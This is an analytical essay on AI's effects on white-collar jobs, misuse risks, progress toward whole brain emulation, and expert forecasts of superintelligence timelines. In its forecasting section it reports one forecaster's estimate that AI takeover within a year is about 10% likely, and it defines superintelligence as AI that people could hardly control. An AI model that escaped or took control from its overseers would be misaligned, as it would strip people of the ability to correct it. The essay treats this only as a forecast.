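Employment data give an earlier hint of change. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) reports a November study by RAISE US and the Burning Glass Institute, a labour-market research group, which found that the United States has about 31.9 million white-collar jobs, 1.5 million fewer than if growth had continued on its 2005–2019 path. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The researchers say this is mostly because employers didn't hire people, rather than because they laid them off.

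The researchers caution that AI may not fully explain the gap. Interest rates also rose, and companies that had hired heavily during the pandemic cut back. The timing partly supports these other explanations, because in April 2023 ChatGPT was five months old and far too unreliable to replace hundreds of thousands of office workers. AI could still have become the main cause later, as seems to have happened with the acceleration at Anthropic. The figure of 1.5 million also assumes that white-collar jobs would otherwise have kept growing as they did before 2020.

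In industries that use AI widely, the share of job advertisements for beginners was 3% to 8% below its 2021–2026 average in the year to June 2026, while it barely changed in the economy as a whole. But technology firms both use a lot of AI and hired unusually heavily in 2021, so this comparison doesn't fully separate the effect of AI from the effect of that earlier hiring.

*The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* (Edlich and Slok, 2026) compares wages and employment in the occupations that use AI most with those in other occupations from 2015 to 2025. Edlich and Slok, who work for the investment firm Apollo, used records of what people do with Claude to identify the occupations with the most AI use. After 2023, growth in inflation-adjusted wages fell by 6.7% in those occupations, but the researchers detected no effect on employment. They suggest that firms are keeping the gains from AI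 by paying less instead of employing fewer people.

That explanation is doubtful, because the effect was concentrated among low-paid workers and service workers. The top earners, who include many programmers, showed no significant effect. Low-paid workers had won unusually large raises during the labour shortages after the pandemic, and part of the slowdown may be the end of that boom. The data also stop before the strongest agents arrived. Brookings' *Traditional labor market data isn’t keeping up with jobs* adds that official statistics can miss new kinds of jobs, which would make the losses easier to see than the gains.

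Projections for the next few years differ less than their headlines suggest. Anthropic has described three levels of disruption, and *How AI could wipe out one in five white-collar jobs* (Jassem, 2026) reports that a loss of one in five could happen within four years. That would be about 6.4 million of 31.9 million jobs, or 1.6 million a year. *Workforce in motion* (McKinsey, 2026) is more reassuring, projecting that the economy could create more jobs over the next decade than automation replaces. But it also estimates that 6 to 16 million workers in shrinking occupations may need to find new ones, or 0.6 to 1.6 million a year. The two projections count different groups of workers, so they are only roughly comparable. Much of the difference in tone comes from how many new jobs each expects. Even in McKinsey's projection, only about one in seven displaced workers could move into a growing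 occupation with little or no retraining.

### Dangers that don't wait for adoption

AI could be dangerous even if it changes the economy slowly. In *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* (2026), the economics blogger Noah Smith says nearly every discussion of AI safety he hears in San Francisco is about whether recursive self-improvement is near and whether to slow AI down to prevent it. He increasingly doubts this is the right discussion, because AI could become dangerous without an intelligence explosion.

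Naam worries most about biological danger. *AI biosecurity* (Smith and Naam, 2026) discusses the risk that people will use AI to design deadly pathogens. A person could design a virus to kill, which natural viruses do only by accident. This would take a sufficiently capable model and a few people willing to use it, even if AI never improved itself and the economy never adopted it. Naam can therefore be alarmed while doubting that an intelligence explosion is near.

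Smith cites the current wave of cyberattacks as a sign that plenty of people would be willing to start a pandemic. But most hackers want money, and a pandemic could kill the people who started it, so willingness to steal data is weak evidence for his claim. Biological attacks also require physical materials and laboratory work. Cyberattacks are the clearer case, because software is enough to carry them out.

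An attacker can start using a new model the day it is released, while a hospital may take months to update its old computers. In such cases, slow adoption delays defence against attacks as well as the benefits of AI.

How long an effect of AI takes to appear depends largely on who has to act first.

| Effect | Who has to act first |
|---|---|
| Higher national productivity | Most large employers |
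| New medicines in general use | Drug companies, regulators and doctors |
| Fewer jobs for beginners | Individual employers, who can stop hiring before they reorganise anything |
| Faster AI research | A few AI companies |
| Cyberattacks | One attacker |

Narayanan and Kapoor's thesis is convincing for the top two rows and much less so for the bottom two. They argue that AI's benefits and risks arise when people deploy it, which gives society many chances to intervene. That is true when a hospital chooses new software, but criminals can deploy AI without a regulator's permission. They also favour resilience, which means preparing society to withstand the harm it fails to prevent. Kapoor and colleagues call resilience the most neglected defence against AI's risks. But an intelligence explosion would leave less time for this preparation.

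## How far off mind uploading is

AI can improve inside a data centre, but mind uploading also depends on slow laboratory work. Researchers have to preserve a brain, slice it, photograph the slices and find out how living neurons behave. So uploading could be much further away than superhuman AI, even though AI already does some of the work.

Researchers usually call mind uploading whole brain emulation. Sandberg and Bostrom's *Whole Brain Emulation* (2008) distinguishes an emulation, which reproduces the processes inside a brain, from a simulation, which may reproduce only its outward behaviour. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difference with a language model trained on someone's diary. The model could imitate the writer's style, but if asked about a childhood memory missing from the diary, it would probably invent one. An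 emulation would either retrieve the memory or report that it was gone.

### From a brain to a running model

Uploading takes five steps:

1. **Preserve the brain.** Chemicals fix the tissue so that its structure doesn't decay.
2. **Image it.** Microscopes photograph the whole brain finely enough to show every synapse, the junction where one neuron signals to another. This takes a resolution of roughly 15 nanometres (millionths of a millimetre).
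3. **Trace the wiring.** Software follows each neuron from slice to slice, and people correct its mistakes. The result is a wiring map, or connectome.
4. **Work out how the parts behave.** Researchers need to know how strongly each synapse acts, how each neuron responds to signals, and how both change with experience.
5. **Run the model.** A computer calculates the brain's activity from moment to moment, with a real or simulated body to supply sensations and carry out movements.

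Slicing destroys the brain, so nobody can repeat a scan that missed something important.

Preservation is the most advanced of these steps. Aldehyde-stabilised cryopreservation fixes brain tissue with chemicals and then cools it for storage. It stops all brain activity but keeps the wiring intact in laboratory animals. That may be enough to preserve long-term memories, which seem to depend on lasting structure. Surgeons sometimes cool patients until the brain's electrical activity stops, and the patients still have their memories afterwards. Worms have also kept a learned behaviour after freezing and revival, according to *Extending biostasis to pregnancy*, although one of its authors ran that experiment and nobody has independently replicated it.

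The table shows how much larger the later targets are. Most of the figures come from the web version of the report *State of Brain Emulation 2025*. The number of mouse synapses is a rough estimate, calculated by multiplying synapse density by brain volume.

| Animal | Neurons | Synapses | Volume | Wiring map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worm (*C. elegans*) | 300 | 6,200 | 0.002 mm³ (whole body) | Complete |
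| Fruit fly | 140,000 | 50 million | 0.04 mm³ | Complete |
| Mouse | 70 million | About 200 billion | 420–460 mm³ | 1 mm³, or about 0.2% |
| Human | 86 billion | About 170 trillion | 1–1.5 million mm³ | 1 mm³, or about a millionth |

### How much computing power an upload needs

The computing power needed depends on how much biological detail matters. Sandberg and Bostrom estimated it by multiplying the number of parts by the operations each part needs per update and the number of updates per second. For example, a model of whole groups of neurons might have 10 trillion connections, each needing one operation 100 times a second, or 10^15 operations a second in total.

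The last two columns give the year in which Sandberg and Bostrom expected $1 million to buy enough processing power for a human brain. The later date assumes that prices fall as they do for ordinary computers, and the earlier date assumes that they fall faster, as they do for supercomputers.

| Level of detail | Memory (terabytes) | Operations per second | Slower trend | Faster trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
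| Groups of neurons | 50 | 10^15 | 2023 | 2008 |
| Individual neurons that fire | 8,000 | 10^18 | 2042 | 2019 |
| Electrical state of each part of a neuron | 10,000 | 10^22 | 2068 | 2033 |
| Amounts of each protein | 10 million | 10^26 | 2093 | 2048 |
| Every molecule | 3 × 10^14 | 10^43 | 2201 | 2111 |

A tenfold error in estimating the computing power needed moves these dates by only about four to six years, because computing gets cheaper exponentially, but an error about the level of detail needed can move them by decades. Sandberg and Bostrom concluded that human emulation should be possible before mid-century if electrical detail is enough.

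If simple models of neurons are enough, the hardware already exists. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that emulating a human brain would take around 10^19 operations a second and 1,000 to 3,000 terabytes of memory. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*, a 2026 forum post written with help from an AI model, estimates that one upload running at normal human speed would occupy 10,000 to 40,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. The post uses a forecast that the world's stock of AI chips will be equivalent to 40 million H100s by the end of 2026, so an upload that needed 20,000 H100s would use 0.05% of that stock. But if an upload has to track every kind of protein, it would need about ten million times as much processing power.

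### Mapping the wiring

In October 2024 a consortium called FlyWire completed the wiring map of an adult fruit fly's brain, with 139,255 neurons and more than 50 million synapses. The largest detailed map of a mouse's brain so far covers a cubic millimetre of the visual cortex. It contains about 120,000 neurons, nearly as many as the whole fly brain, but ten times as many synapses. Software detected those synapses, and people have checked only a small fraction of the neurons. Researchers have also imaged a cubic millimetre of human cortex and fully corrected the tracing of 104 of its roughly 16,000 neurons.

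The main obstacle to mapping a whole mouse brain is cost. Schons's *Building Brains on a Computer* cites a 2023 estimate by the Wellcome Trust, a British medical charity. Imaging would cost $200–300 million and take about five years with 20 electron microscopes. Correcting the tracing by hand would cost another $7–21 billion, or $100–300 per neuron.

The cost of correcting tracing errors is falling quickly. Zanichelli and colleagues report that the latest AI methods have cut important errors by a factor of ten or more, making correction about as cheap as imaging. If that holds for a whole mouse brain, the cost would fall below $1 billion. Over a longer period, the total cost of mapping a neuron has fallen from about $16,500 for the worm to about $100 for young zebrafish, and *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025) projects about $1 by 2030. At that price, mapping a mouse brain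 would cost $70 million and a human brain $86 billion.

But cheaper tracing doesn't make the microscopes faster. A human brain is about 2,400 times the size of a mouse's, so the same 20 microscopes would need about 12,000 years to scan one. A newer technique, expansion microscopy, swells the tissue until ordinary optical microscopes can show its synapses. It can also label particular proteins, which electron microscopes mostly can't distinguish. The forum post estimates that this approach could scan a human brain in 16,000 microscope-years for about $4 billion. That assumes engineers can combine the fine detail of one existing system with the speed of another, which nobody has done on this scale.

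### Why the worm still has no working copy

The worm *C. elegans* shows how little a wiring map can reveal about how a brain works. Researchers published its map in 1986 after 15 years of work, much of it spent tracing neurons by hand on printed photographs. Nobody has fully emulated the worm in the forty years since.

A wiring map shows which cells connect, but gives little idea of what the connections do. Two synapses can look alike and behave differently. Worm neurons also release chemical messengers that drift to cells the neurons don't touch. In one study, researchers activated neurons with light and measured how others responded, covering 23,433 pairs of neurons. The signals often differed from what the wiring map predicted, partly because of these messengers, which no published simulation of the worm includes.

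Recording a living brain doesn't easily fill the gap. Suppose two neurons always fire together and send a third neuron a combined signal of 10. One might contribute 9 and the other 1, or they might contribute 5 each. Researchers can't tell which is right by watching, but they could by silencing one of the two. They therefore need to interfere with neurons as well as observe them. Even observing is difficult in the worm, because its whole body bends as it moves. The best recordings cover only about half of its neurons.

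Existing models of the worm reproduce only part of its behaviour. OpenWorm, a volunteer project launched in 2011, can produce basic crawling. BAAIWorm, published in 2024, models 136 of the worm's 300 neurons and makes a simulated body zigzag towards an attractive chemical. Its makers adjusted the connections between neurons until the model's activity resembled real recordings. The model can't learn. Another team trained neural networks on recordings from 284 worms and could predict brain activity for up to about 20 seconds. Its results suggest that predicting two minutes of activity would require recordings from about 8,400 worms.

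But the forty-year delay makes the problem look harder than it is. For most of that time, researchers lacked the tools to activate single neurons with light or record many at once. Fewer than 500 people worldwide now work directly on brain emulation, and there has never been a large, well-funded project devoted to the worm. The Transmitter's *Whole-brain, bottom-up neuroscience* (2026) proposes one that would begin with the worm's molecules and later extend to zebrafish, mice and people.

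In *Compiling molecular ultrastructure into neural dynamics* (2026), Kording, Arkhipov and colleagues propose training an AI system to predict how a synapse or neuron behaves from detailed images of its shape and molecules. If it worked, researchers could apply it to any brain they had imaged, without recording that brain's activity. They would need measurements from hundreds of types of synapse, but not from every synapse.

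The obstacle is a lack of training data. Researchers would have to disturb living tissue, measure its response, and then image the molecules in the same tissue. No large standard collection of these paired measurements exists. Kording and colleagues suggest testing the idea on the retina, where scientists can control the light going in and record the signals coming out. They accept that the whole programme fails if the idea doesn't work there.

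### The fly that wasn't uploaded

Fly models have had more success. In 2024 Philip Shiu and colleagues published a model of the entire fly brain with highly simplified neurons. It predicted which neurons respond to particular sensations and identified pathways involved in feeding and grooming. This is good evidence that wiring alone carries a lot of information about behaviour, at least for reflexes that most flies share. The model leaves out learning, hormones and hunger.

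A second team modelled the fly's visual system, taking the wiring from the map and setting the unknown connection strengths by training the network to detect motion. The network's predictions matched real recordings across dozens of experiments. Kording and colleagues warn that strengths found this way may need refitting for a different task.

In March 2026 Michael Andregg, who runs the startup Eon Systems, announced: "We've uploaded a fruit fly." The company had connected Shiu's brain model to an existing simulation of a fly's body. Every 15 milliseconds, events in a virtual world activate sensory neurons in the brain model. A few output neurons then select an action, such as "turn left" or "groom", and the simulated body carries it out. In the video, the fly walks to some food, stops to clean itself, and eats.

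But separate software, not the brain model, controls the legs. It had already learned to walk by imitating real flies. *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* points out that a short script with rules such as "if dust, groom" would produce much the same video. It also notes that the system leaves out about 15,000 neurons in the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord, which coordinate the legs of a real fly.

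Eon Systems' own account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), is more careful than the company's announcement. It describes the visual activity in the video as somewhat "decorative" and warns against treating the result as proof that structure alone can recover all of a fly's behaviour. Carboncopies' *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* calls for agreed definitions and tests of success, which would make such announcements easier to judge.

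A reader of the critique defended imperfect models, arguing that neurons in larger brains are more interchangeable than in a worm, where each has a special job and a mistake about one can ruin the result. In larger brains, the wiring may therefore matter more and the details of each cell less. Another reader replied that brains may tolerate random errors but not systematic ones, citing LSD as a tiny chemical change with large effects.

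The real difficulty in mind uploading is systematic error in the brain model. If a neuron has 10,000 inputs of similar strength and the model gets each of them wrong by a random 10% or so, the errors mostly cancel and the total is off by about 0.1%. If the model makes all of them 10% too strong, the total is off by 10%, however many inputs there are. A larger brain would therefore average out random measurement errors, but not the error caused by leaving a mechanism out of the model.

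### What neuroscientists expect

*What are memories made of?* (Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie, 2025) surveyed 312 neuroscientists between August and October 2024. Of these, 33 had published research on how the brain stores memories, and the other 279 had presented work at a computational neuroscience conference. Most (70.5%) agreed that long-term memories consist mainly of lasting changes in which neurons are connected and how strongly.

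They agreed much less about whether anyone could read those memories. Only 45.6% thought it possible in principle to extract a specific memory from a complete snapshot of a brain's structure, including its molecules, while 32.1% disagreed. The median respondent gave a 40% chance that a well-preserved brain, combined with recordings from other animals of the same species, could in theory yield an emulation with the original's memories. The median estimate rose to 62% with recordings from the same animal before its death.

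Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues also asked when someone would first emulate each species. These are the median answers:

| Species | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worm | 2035 | 2045 | 2055 |
| Mouse | 2045 | 2065 | 2095 |
| Human | 2075 | 2125 | 2200 |

The date for humans is rough, because respondents chose from a list that jumped from 2095 to 2125 and then to 2150. Only 12.1% of the memory experts and 7.3% of the conference group replied. The invitation didn't mention uploading, so the sample probably isn't full of enthusiasts, but studying neurons doesn't make someone good at forecasting technology a century ahead.

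People who work on emulation are more optimistic about small brains. The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (2025) concludes that faithfully capturing a brain of under a million neurons may be possible within the decade, for a few hundred million dollars at most. Shiu co-wrote the report and holds shares in Eon, so at least one of its authors benefits from optimism. But the report also describes what a well-funded project could do, whereas the survey asked what would happen.

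### Would superhuman AI make uploading quick?

The survey's question about dates didn't cover what would happen if superhuman AI arrived first. Such AI could speed up uploading enormously, because so few people work on it now. Experts spent three and a half hours per neuron correcting the human sample. At that rate, checking a whole human brain would take 300 billion hours. Capable AI would remove nearly all of that work. It could also design the experiments, and perhaps replace some with simulations of the molecules inside a synapse. An economy transformed by AI could easily afford the microscopes.

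The forum post considers which steps would still take time if superhuman AI arrived tomorrow.

| Step | Time needed |
|---|---|
| Growing neurons for experiments | At least several months |
| Testing the whole process on mice | At least several months |
| Chemically preparing a human brain | Several weeks |
| Imaging a human brain | A year with 16,000 microscopes, or three months with 64,000 |

Its author estimates a total of about six months if simulations replace most experiments and everything works the first time, but thinks more than a year is more realistic. More microscopes would shorten the imaging, but growing more neurons would not make each one mature faster.

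Even a year is closer to a minimum than a forecast. Nobody knows how many measurements researchers would need to learn the rules by which synapses change over hours and days. Without those rules, an upload might think normally for a few minutes but never form a lasting memory. The post estimates that a million measurements would cost about $100 million and a hundred million would cost $5–10 billion.

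Mistakes in the rules could also take a long time to show. Suppose an error makes an upload's memories fade by an extra 1% a month. Tests probably wouldn't detect it after a month, but after five years the memories would have lost 45% of their original strength. Engineers could run the upload faster than real time to look for such drift, but they would have to compare it with a living animal, which ages at the usual speed. A cautious team would probably want years of results from mice, and then from monkeys, before it destroyed a human brain.

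The forecasts of 2125 and "a year after superhuman AI" contradict each other less than they seem to. Suppose superhuman AI arrives in 2030, when neuroscientists expect about 95 years of work to remain. If AI makes 90% of that work instantaneous and can't speed up the rest, uploading still takes nine and a half years. Finishing in one year would require AI to make about 99% of the work instantaneous. That is possible, because much of the expected time is due to small budgets and few researchers, and AI could run many of the experiments at the same time. But experiments that have to be done one after another limit how fast this can go, and nobody has a good estimate of how many there are.

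### Hanson's uploads-first scenario

Robin Hanson has explored the opposite order, in which uploads arrive before any other human-level AI. He described it in a 1994 essay and at length in his 2016 book *The Age of Em*, where an "em" is an emulated person. In his scenario, companies copy the most productive people by the million and run them at high speed. Competition among the copies pushes wages down towards the cost of the computers they run on, and the economy doubles every month or so. In his reading of economic history, this em economy could be the next growth mode.

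Hanson puts uploads first because he thinks people can copy a machine without understanding it. Sandberg and Bostrom make the same assumption. An emulator needs a list of the brain's parts and the rules for how each part affects its neighbours, but no theory of intelligence. When Hanson first wrote, AI seemed to require such a theory, and progress towards one was slow.

Developments over the past decade have undermined this argument. AI companies found that they could also build capable systems without a theory of intelligence, by training large networks on a great deal of data, and AI can now do research-level mathematics. Attempts to emulate the worm have shown that copying a brain requires a detailed understanding of its parts, and no emulation can do everything a worm does. Hanson's order would now require AI to stall for decades while neuroscience advanced quickly without its help, which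 looks very unlikely.

Much of his economics could still apply, because it depends on whether companies can copy workers cheaply, not on where the workers' minds came from.

His scenario also shows why a late arrival could be sudden. If computing power were the last obstacle, the first uploads would be slow and expensive, and their numbers would grow only as chips became cheaper. But the last obstacle now seems likely to be understanding neurons, in which case plenty of chips will already exist when the first upload is possible. At 20,000 chips per upload, the 100 million H100-equivalents forecast in the forum post for the end of 2027 could run 5,000 uploads if they did nothing else. Ten more yearly doublings would raise that to about five million. If superhuman AI comes first, though, those chips could also run AI workers, and the singularity would already have started when uploads arrived.

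## What forecasters predict, and how to weigh it

People have been publishing dates for superhuman AI since the 1960s, and some of those dates have passed. I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that people would more likely than not build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century, but no one did. Four later forecasts are harder to score.

| Forecaster | Forecast | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
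| Vinge, 1993 | The means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years | Late, but his outer limit of 2030 is still ahead |
| Moravec, 1998 | Cheap machines with the computing power of a brain in the 2020s | Roughly right |
| Kurzweil, 2005 | People transcend biology in about 2045 | Open |
| Aaronson, 2008 | Human-level AI after "many more centuries or millennia" | Open, but looks far too late |

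A critic had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had spent thirty years promising success within thirty years, so Vinge gave exact years. He said he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence came before 2005 or after 2030. In the failure he described, computer hardware would stop improving in the early 2000s because nobody could automate the design work, leaving the world with very powerful machines that never "woke up". Hardware kept improving, so that version of failure did not happen.

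Moravec expected a brain's worth of computing, about 100 trillion instructions a second, to cost around $1,000. A top graphics card for a home computer now does about that many simple calculations a second and costs roughly $2,000. But he thought AI would have to wait for cheap hardware, since nobody would use a machine worth tens of millions of dollars to imitate one person. Companies have spent billions on AI because they can sell the use of one trained model to millions of people.

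In *The Singularity Is Far*, Aaronson expected a long wait mainly because researchers couldn't yet answer much easier questions that seemed to come first. Yudkowsky replied in the comments that not knowing how to build something is different from knowing that it is far away. He wrote that powered flight looked fifty years off or impossible even when it was five years off. AI has since gone from poor conversation to research-level mathematics in much less than a century, so Yudkowsky's argument has held up better. His point applies equally to people who are sure that AI is close.

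The wider record is also discouraging. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report for the research organisation RAND, cites an analysis of 95 old predictions in which experts did no better than anyone else. Forecasters tended to put human-level AI 15 to 25 years ahead, whatever year they were writing in.

Company leaders have often been too early. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had settled five well-known predictions by September, and only one came true, that AI would win a gold medal at the mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Elon Musk's forecast of AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025 failed. The site picks the loudest claims, so its failure rate isn't typical. One of the misses was also close. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, expected AI to write 90% of code in 2025,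 and by May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80% of the code added to Anthropic's own codebase.

### How "AI 2027" has fared

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI fully automates coding and then becomes superintelligent, all during 2027. The scenario included enough numbers to be checked, and Lifland and Kokotajlo, who co-wrote it, checked its predictions for 2025 in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026).

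| Measure | *AI 2027* | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on a standard programming test, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| OpenAI's annualized revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| OpenAI valued at $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |

Overall, they judged that the measurable quantities had moved at about 65% of the predicted pace, and in July 2026 they raised the figure to about 75%. At 65%, the year-long takeoff would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. At 75%, by the same arithmetic, it would run from about August 2027 to the end of 2028. They think most of the scenario's qualitative predictions were on pace, such as the prediction that coding agents would be impressive in demonstrations but unreliable in practice.

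A forecast is good by this field's standards if events move only a third slower than it predicted. But the authors graded their own forecast, and some of the grades depend on judgement. For example, time horizons grew at the pace the group's actual model predicted, but at only 66% of the pace shown in its published curve, which contained an error. Events in 2025 also could not test the claim that made the scenario famous, that automated research would lead to superintelligence within a year.

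Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* is a broader test with the same limitation. It covers 421 people who made predictions for the end of 2025. Their median forecast for a very hard mathematics test was 40%, and the best AI score was 40.7%. On a cybersecurity test they expected 62%, and AI reached 82%. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have a combined annualized revenue of $16 billion, about half of the actual $30.4 billion. They also overestimated how much the American public would worry about technology.

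People who expected human-level AI by 2030 did about as well at one-year forecasts as people who expected it later. Accuracy over one year is a poor guide to whose long-range date to believe, because two forecasters can agree about next year's test scores but interpret them so differently that their dates for human-level AI are decades apart.

### What AI researchers and forecasting panels expect

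*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) is the largest survey of AI researchers. It questioned 2,778 people in autumn 2023 who had published at leading conferences or in a leading journal. Their combined answers gave a 50% chance that by 2047 machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people. For every occupation, the 50% date was 2116.

An occupation is a collection of tasks, so the second event should come at about the same time as the first, if not earlier. The 69-year gap probably comes mostly from wording. Before answering the question about all occupations, respondents had to think about particular ones, such as surgeon and truck driver, and this may have reminded them of difficulties.

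The way the question was asked also affected the answers. Respondents who were asked when the chance of success would reach 50% gave answers that came to 17 years, while those who were asked for the chance within 10, 20 and 50 years gave answers that implied 34. The published forecast of 2047 combines the two. A similar survey one year earlier had produced 2060.

Respondents also expected AI to take 27 years to solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem, but it took about three. This is one of 39 tasks in the survey, and the error doesn't justify shortening all the other forecasts by the same amount, since tasks like wiring a new house (17 years) also require physical work. But it was among the tasks that respondents expected to take longest, and it shows how wrong a large group of specialists can be about their own field.

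A newer panel gives similar dates to the 2047 estimate. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports answers from April and May. The event was that most of the panel would agree that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists, defined as a system that:

- outperforms 90% of human professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the non-physical tasks;
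- costs at most five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour.

The median expert gave AGI an 80% chance of arriving before 2100 and, if it did, expected it in 2050. Superforecasters, people with an excellent record on short-term questions, said 2047. After allowing for the 20% chance that AGI doesn't come this century, the experts' date for even odds is roughly 2057, rather than 2050.

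The same panel was too cautious about the near future. Its experts expected the longest software task that AI could do with 80% reliability to grow from 1.5 hours to 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. METR measured 3.1 hours on May 8, before the survey closed.

The forecast on Metaculus, a public forecasting platform, has shortened the most. According to Sarma and colleagues, its median date for AGI moved from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026, which cut the expected wait from about fifty years to seven. Metaculus's definition of AGI is easier to meet than most. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* found that all five groups of forecasters it reviewed had shortened their estimates and that none was especially reliable.

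### The forecasts of November 2026

In November, several well-known forecasters moved their predicted dates much earlier, after METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before.

The AI Futures Project made the most specific change. Its leading author, Daniel Kokotajlo, had already moved back and forth. By Sarma and colleagues' account, he shifted his date for AGI from about 2027 to about 2030 in late 2025. In April 2026, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, brought his date for fully automated coding forward from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August the group's dates hardly changed, according to Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. Less than three months later came Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, with two new forecasts that assume no deliberate slowdown:

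- A "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027. A company would then rather have only AI researchers than a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI.
- There is a 35–65% chance that AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks, and so able to automate all white-collar work, will arrive before 2028.

In August, even the most aggressive version of the group's own model gave less than a 4% chance that by November AI would be speeding up progress as much as METR's figures implied. The group acknowledged that the model was wrong but had not worked out why.

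Paul Christiano's change is more striking, because he was the leading defender of a smooth takeoff. In an interview, Patel (2026), *Paul Christiano*, he gave about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if nobody slows down, meaning AI so much better than people at almost everything that they would have little chance of controlling it. He put the risk of an AI takeover in the next year nearer to 10% than 1%. Constantin (2026), *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, reports that Christiano changed his mind because of METR's findings and the hundreds of mathematical results that AI had produced in about a month. In 2021 he had thought it very likely that world output would grow by 10% in some year before any catastrophe. If superintelligence arrived in 2027, there would hardly be time for such a year of growth first.

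### Patel's argument from mathematics

Dwarkesh Patel, who interviewed Christiano, also changed his mind. Earlier in 2026, he would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In Patel (2026), *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, he expects AI to match the best human experts in every field by 2030, possibly in 2027.

His argument has three steps:

1. AI went from failing at four-digit addition in 2023 to solving a Millennium Prize problem in 2026. It did so through great persistence and by connecting ideas from neighbouring fields.
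2. AI research rewards the same strengths. Companies don't need a deep theory of why a method works, so long as it makes models better.
3. AI will therefore soon make the same rapid progress in AI research, and the results will speed up everything else.

He supports the second step with the transformer, the 2017 design behind today's language models. A researcher friend argues that people could have invented it two years earlier by combining ideas already in print. If so, there may be many more such combinations that nobody has had the patience to try.

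Toby Ord objects that AI has shown little sign of asking powerful questions or opening new areas of mathematics. Patel answers that AI solved a Millennium Prize problem without that ability. He adds that the ability matters less in AI research, where grinding through well-defined problems is more useful than it is in mathematics. This answers Ord well, but the comparison with mathematics has another weakness. A computer can check a finished proof with little computation, whereas the only sure way to check an idea for training large models is to train one. An AI searching in 2015 would have found the transformer among thousands of combinations that looked just as promising, and would have needed chips to find out which worked. Patel's argument is therefore much stronger if small experiments reliably predict what large models will do.

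He also cites more direct evidence from Anthropic, which counts Claude as having led more than 26% of the company's AI research work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. That is a very fast rise, though the remaining work may well be harder to hand over.

### Forecasters who expect a longer wait

Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, debated Kokotajlo in Patel (2026), *AI researchers debate what we should do next*. Erdil gives a 10–20% chance that, within three years, AI will improve itself by many orders of magnitude using a roughly fixed stock of chips and data. Kokotajlo gives more than 50%. Erdil thinks the evidence for such a long feedback loop is too weak. His median date for full automation is 2040.

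Yann LeCun, who won the Turing Award for his work on neural networks, argues that language models can't reach human-level intelligence because they lack an internal model of the physical world and can't plan. He has proposed a different design that would learn by observation. Yet in 2024 he said that human-level AI would take "several years if not a decade", while warning that it could take much longer. Narayanan and Kapoor instead doubt that even very capable AI would quickly change the economy.

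In 2008, a forecast of 2040 would have placed Erdil among the enthusiasts. Few of today's prominent sceptics defend a timeline of centuries like Aaronson's. The forecasts below are closer together than the old ones, but they give dates for quite different events.

| Forecaster and date | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Grace and colleagues, autumn 2023 | Machines can do every task better and more cheaply | 50% by 2047 |
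| Grace and colleagues, autumn 2023 | Machines can do every occupation better and more cheaply | 50% by 2116 |
| LeCun, 2024 | Human-level AI | Several years to a decade, perhaps much longer |
| Metaculus, early 2026 | AGI by the platform's own tests | About 2033 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, spring 2026 | Most of an expert panel agrees that AGI exists | 2050, if before 2100 |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | AI researchers that could replace the best human ones | Probably 2027 |
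| Christiano, November 2026 | Superintelligence beyond human control | About 1 in 3 within a year |
| Patel, November 2026 | AI equal to the best experts in every field | By 2030 |
| Erdil, November 2026 | A large software-only intelligence explosion | 10–20% within three years |
| Erdil, November 2026 | Full automation | 2040 |

### Forecasts of different events

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, lists six things people may mean by a timeline. They include the arrival of a system with some stated ability, its first large effect on the physical world, the point when people are no longer involved in AI research, and the point after which human decisions can't change the outcome. Years could separate any two of these. Someone could accept the AI Futures Project's date for AI researchers, Erdil's date for full automation, and the neuroscientists' date of 2125 for uploading a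 human without contradiction.

Many forecasts are also conditional. Christiano and the AI Futures Project both assume that nobody slows AI down on purpose. If companies agreed to a pause in January, superintelligence would probably not arrive in 2027, and that would be no evidence against either forecast. The forecasters' warnings might even have caused the pause. Forecasts can also help to fulfil themselves, as when chip companies made a target of Moore's law, the prediction that chips would keep doubling in complexity every couple of years.

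Erdil's 10–20% over three years is about 3–7% a year if spread evenly. Christiano's one in three for the next year is roughly five to ten times as high. They disagree a good deal, but part of the gap may be because Erdil's figure covers only an explosion driven by software.

### How far one piece of evidence should move a belief

A reader who had thought a fast singularity unlikely can use Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief, to work out how much METR's report should change that view. In the fast scenario, AI takes over nearly all AI research by the end of 2028 and becomes superintelligent within about a year. In the slow scenario, people are still doing essential parts of the research at the end of 2028. For simplicity, the calculation leaves out anything in between.

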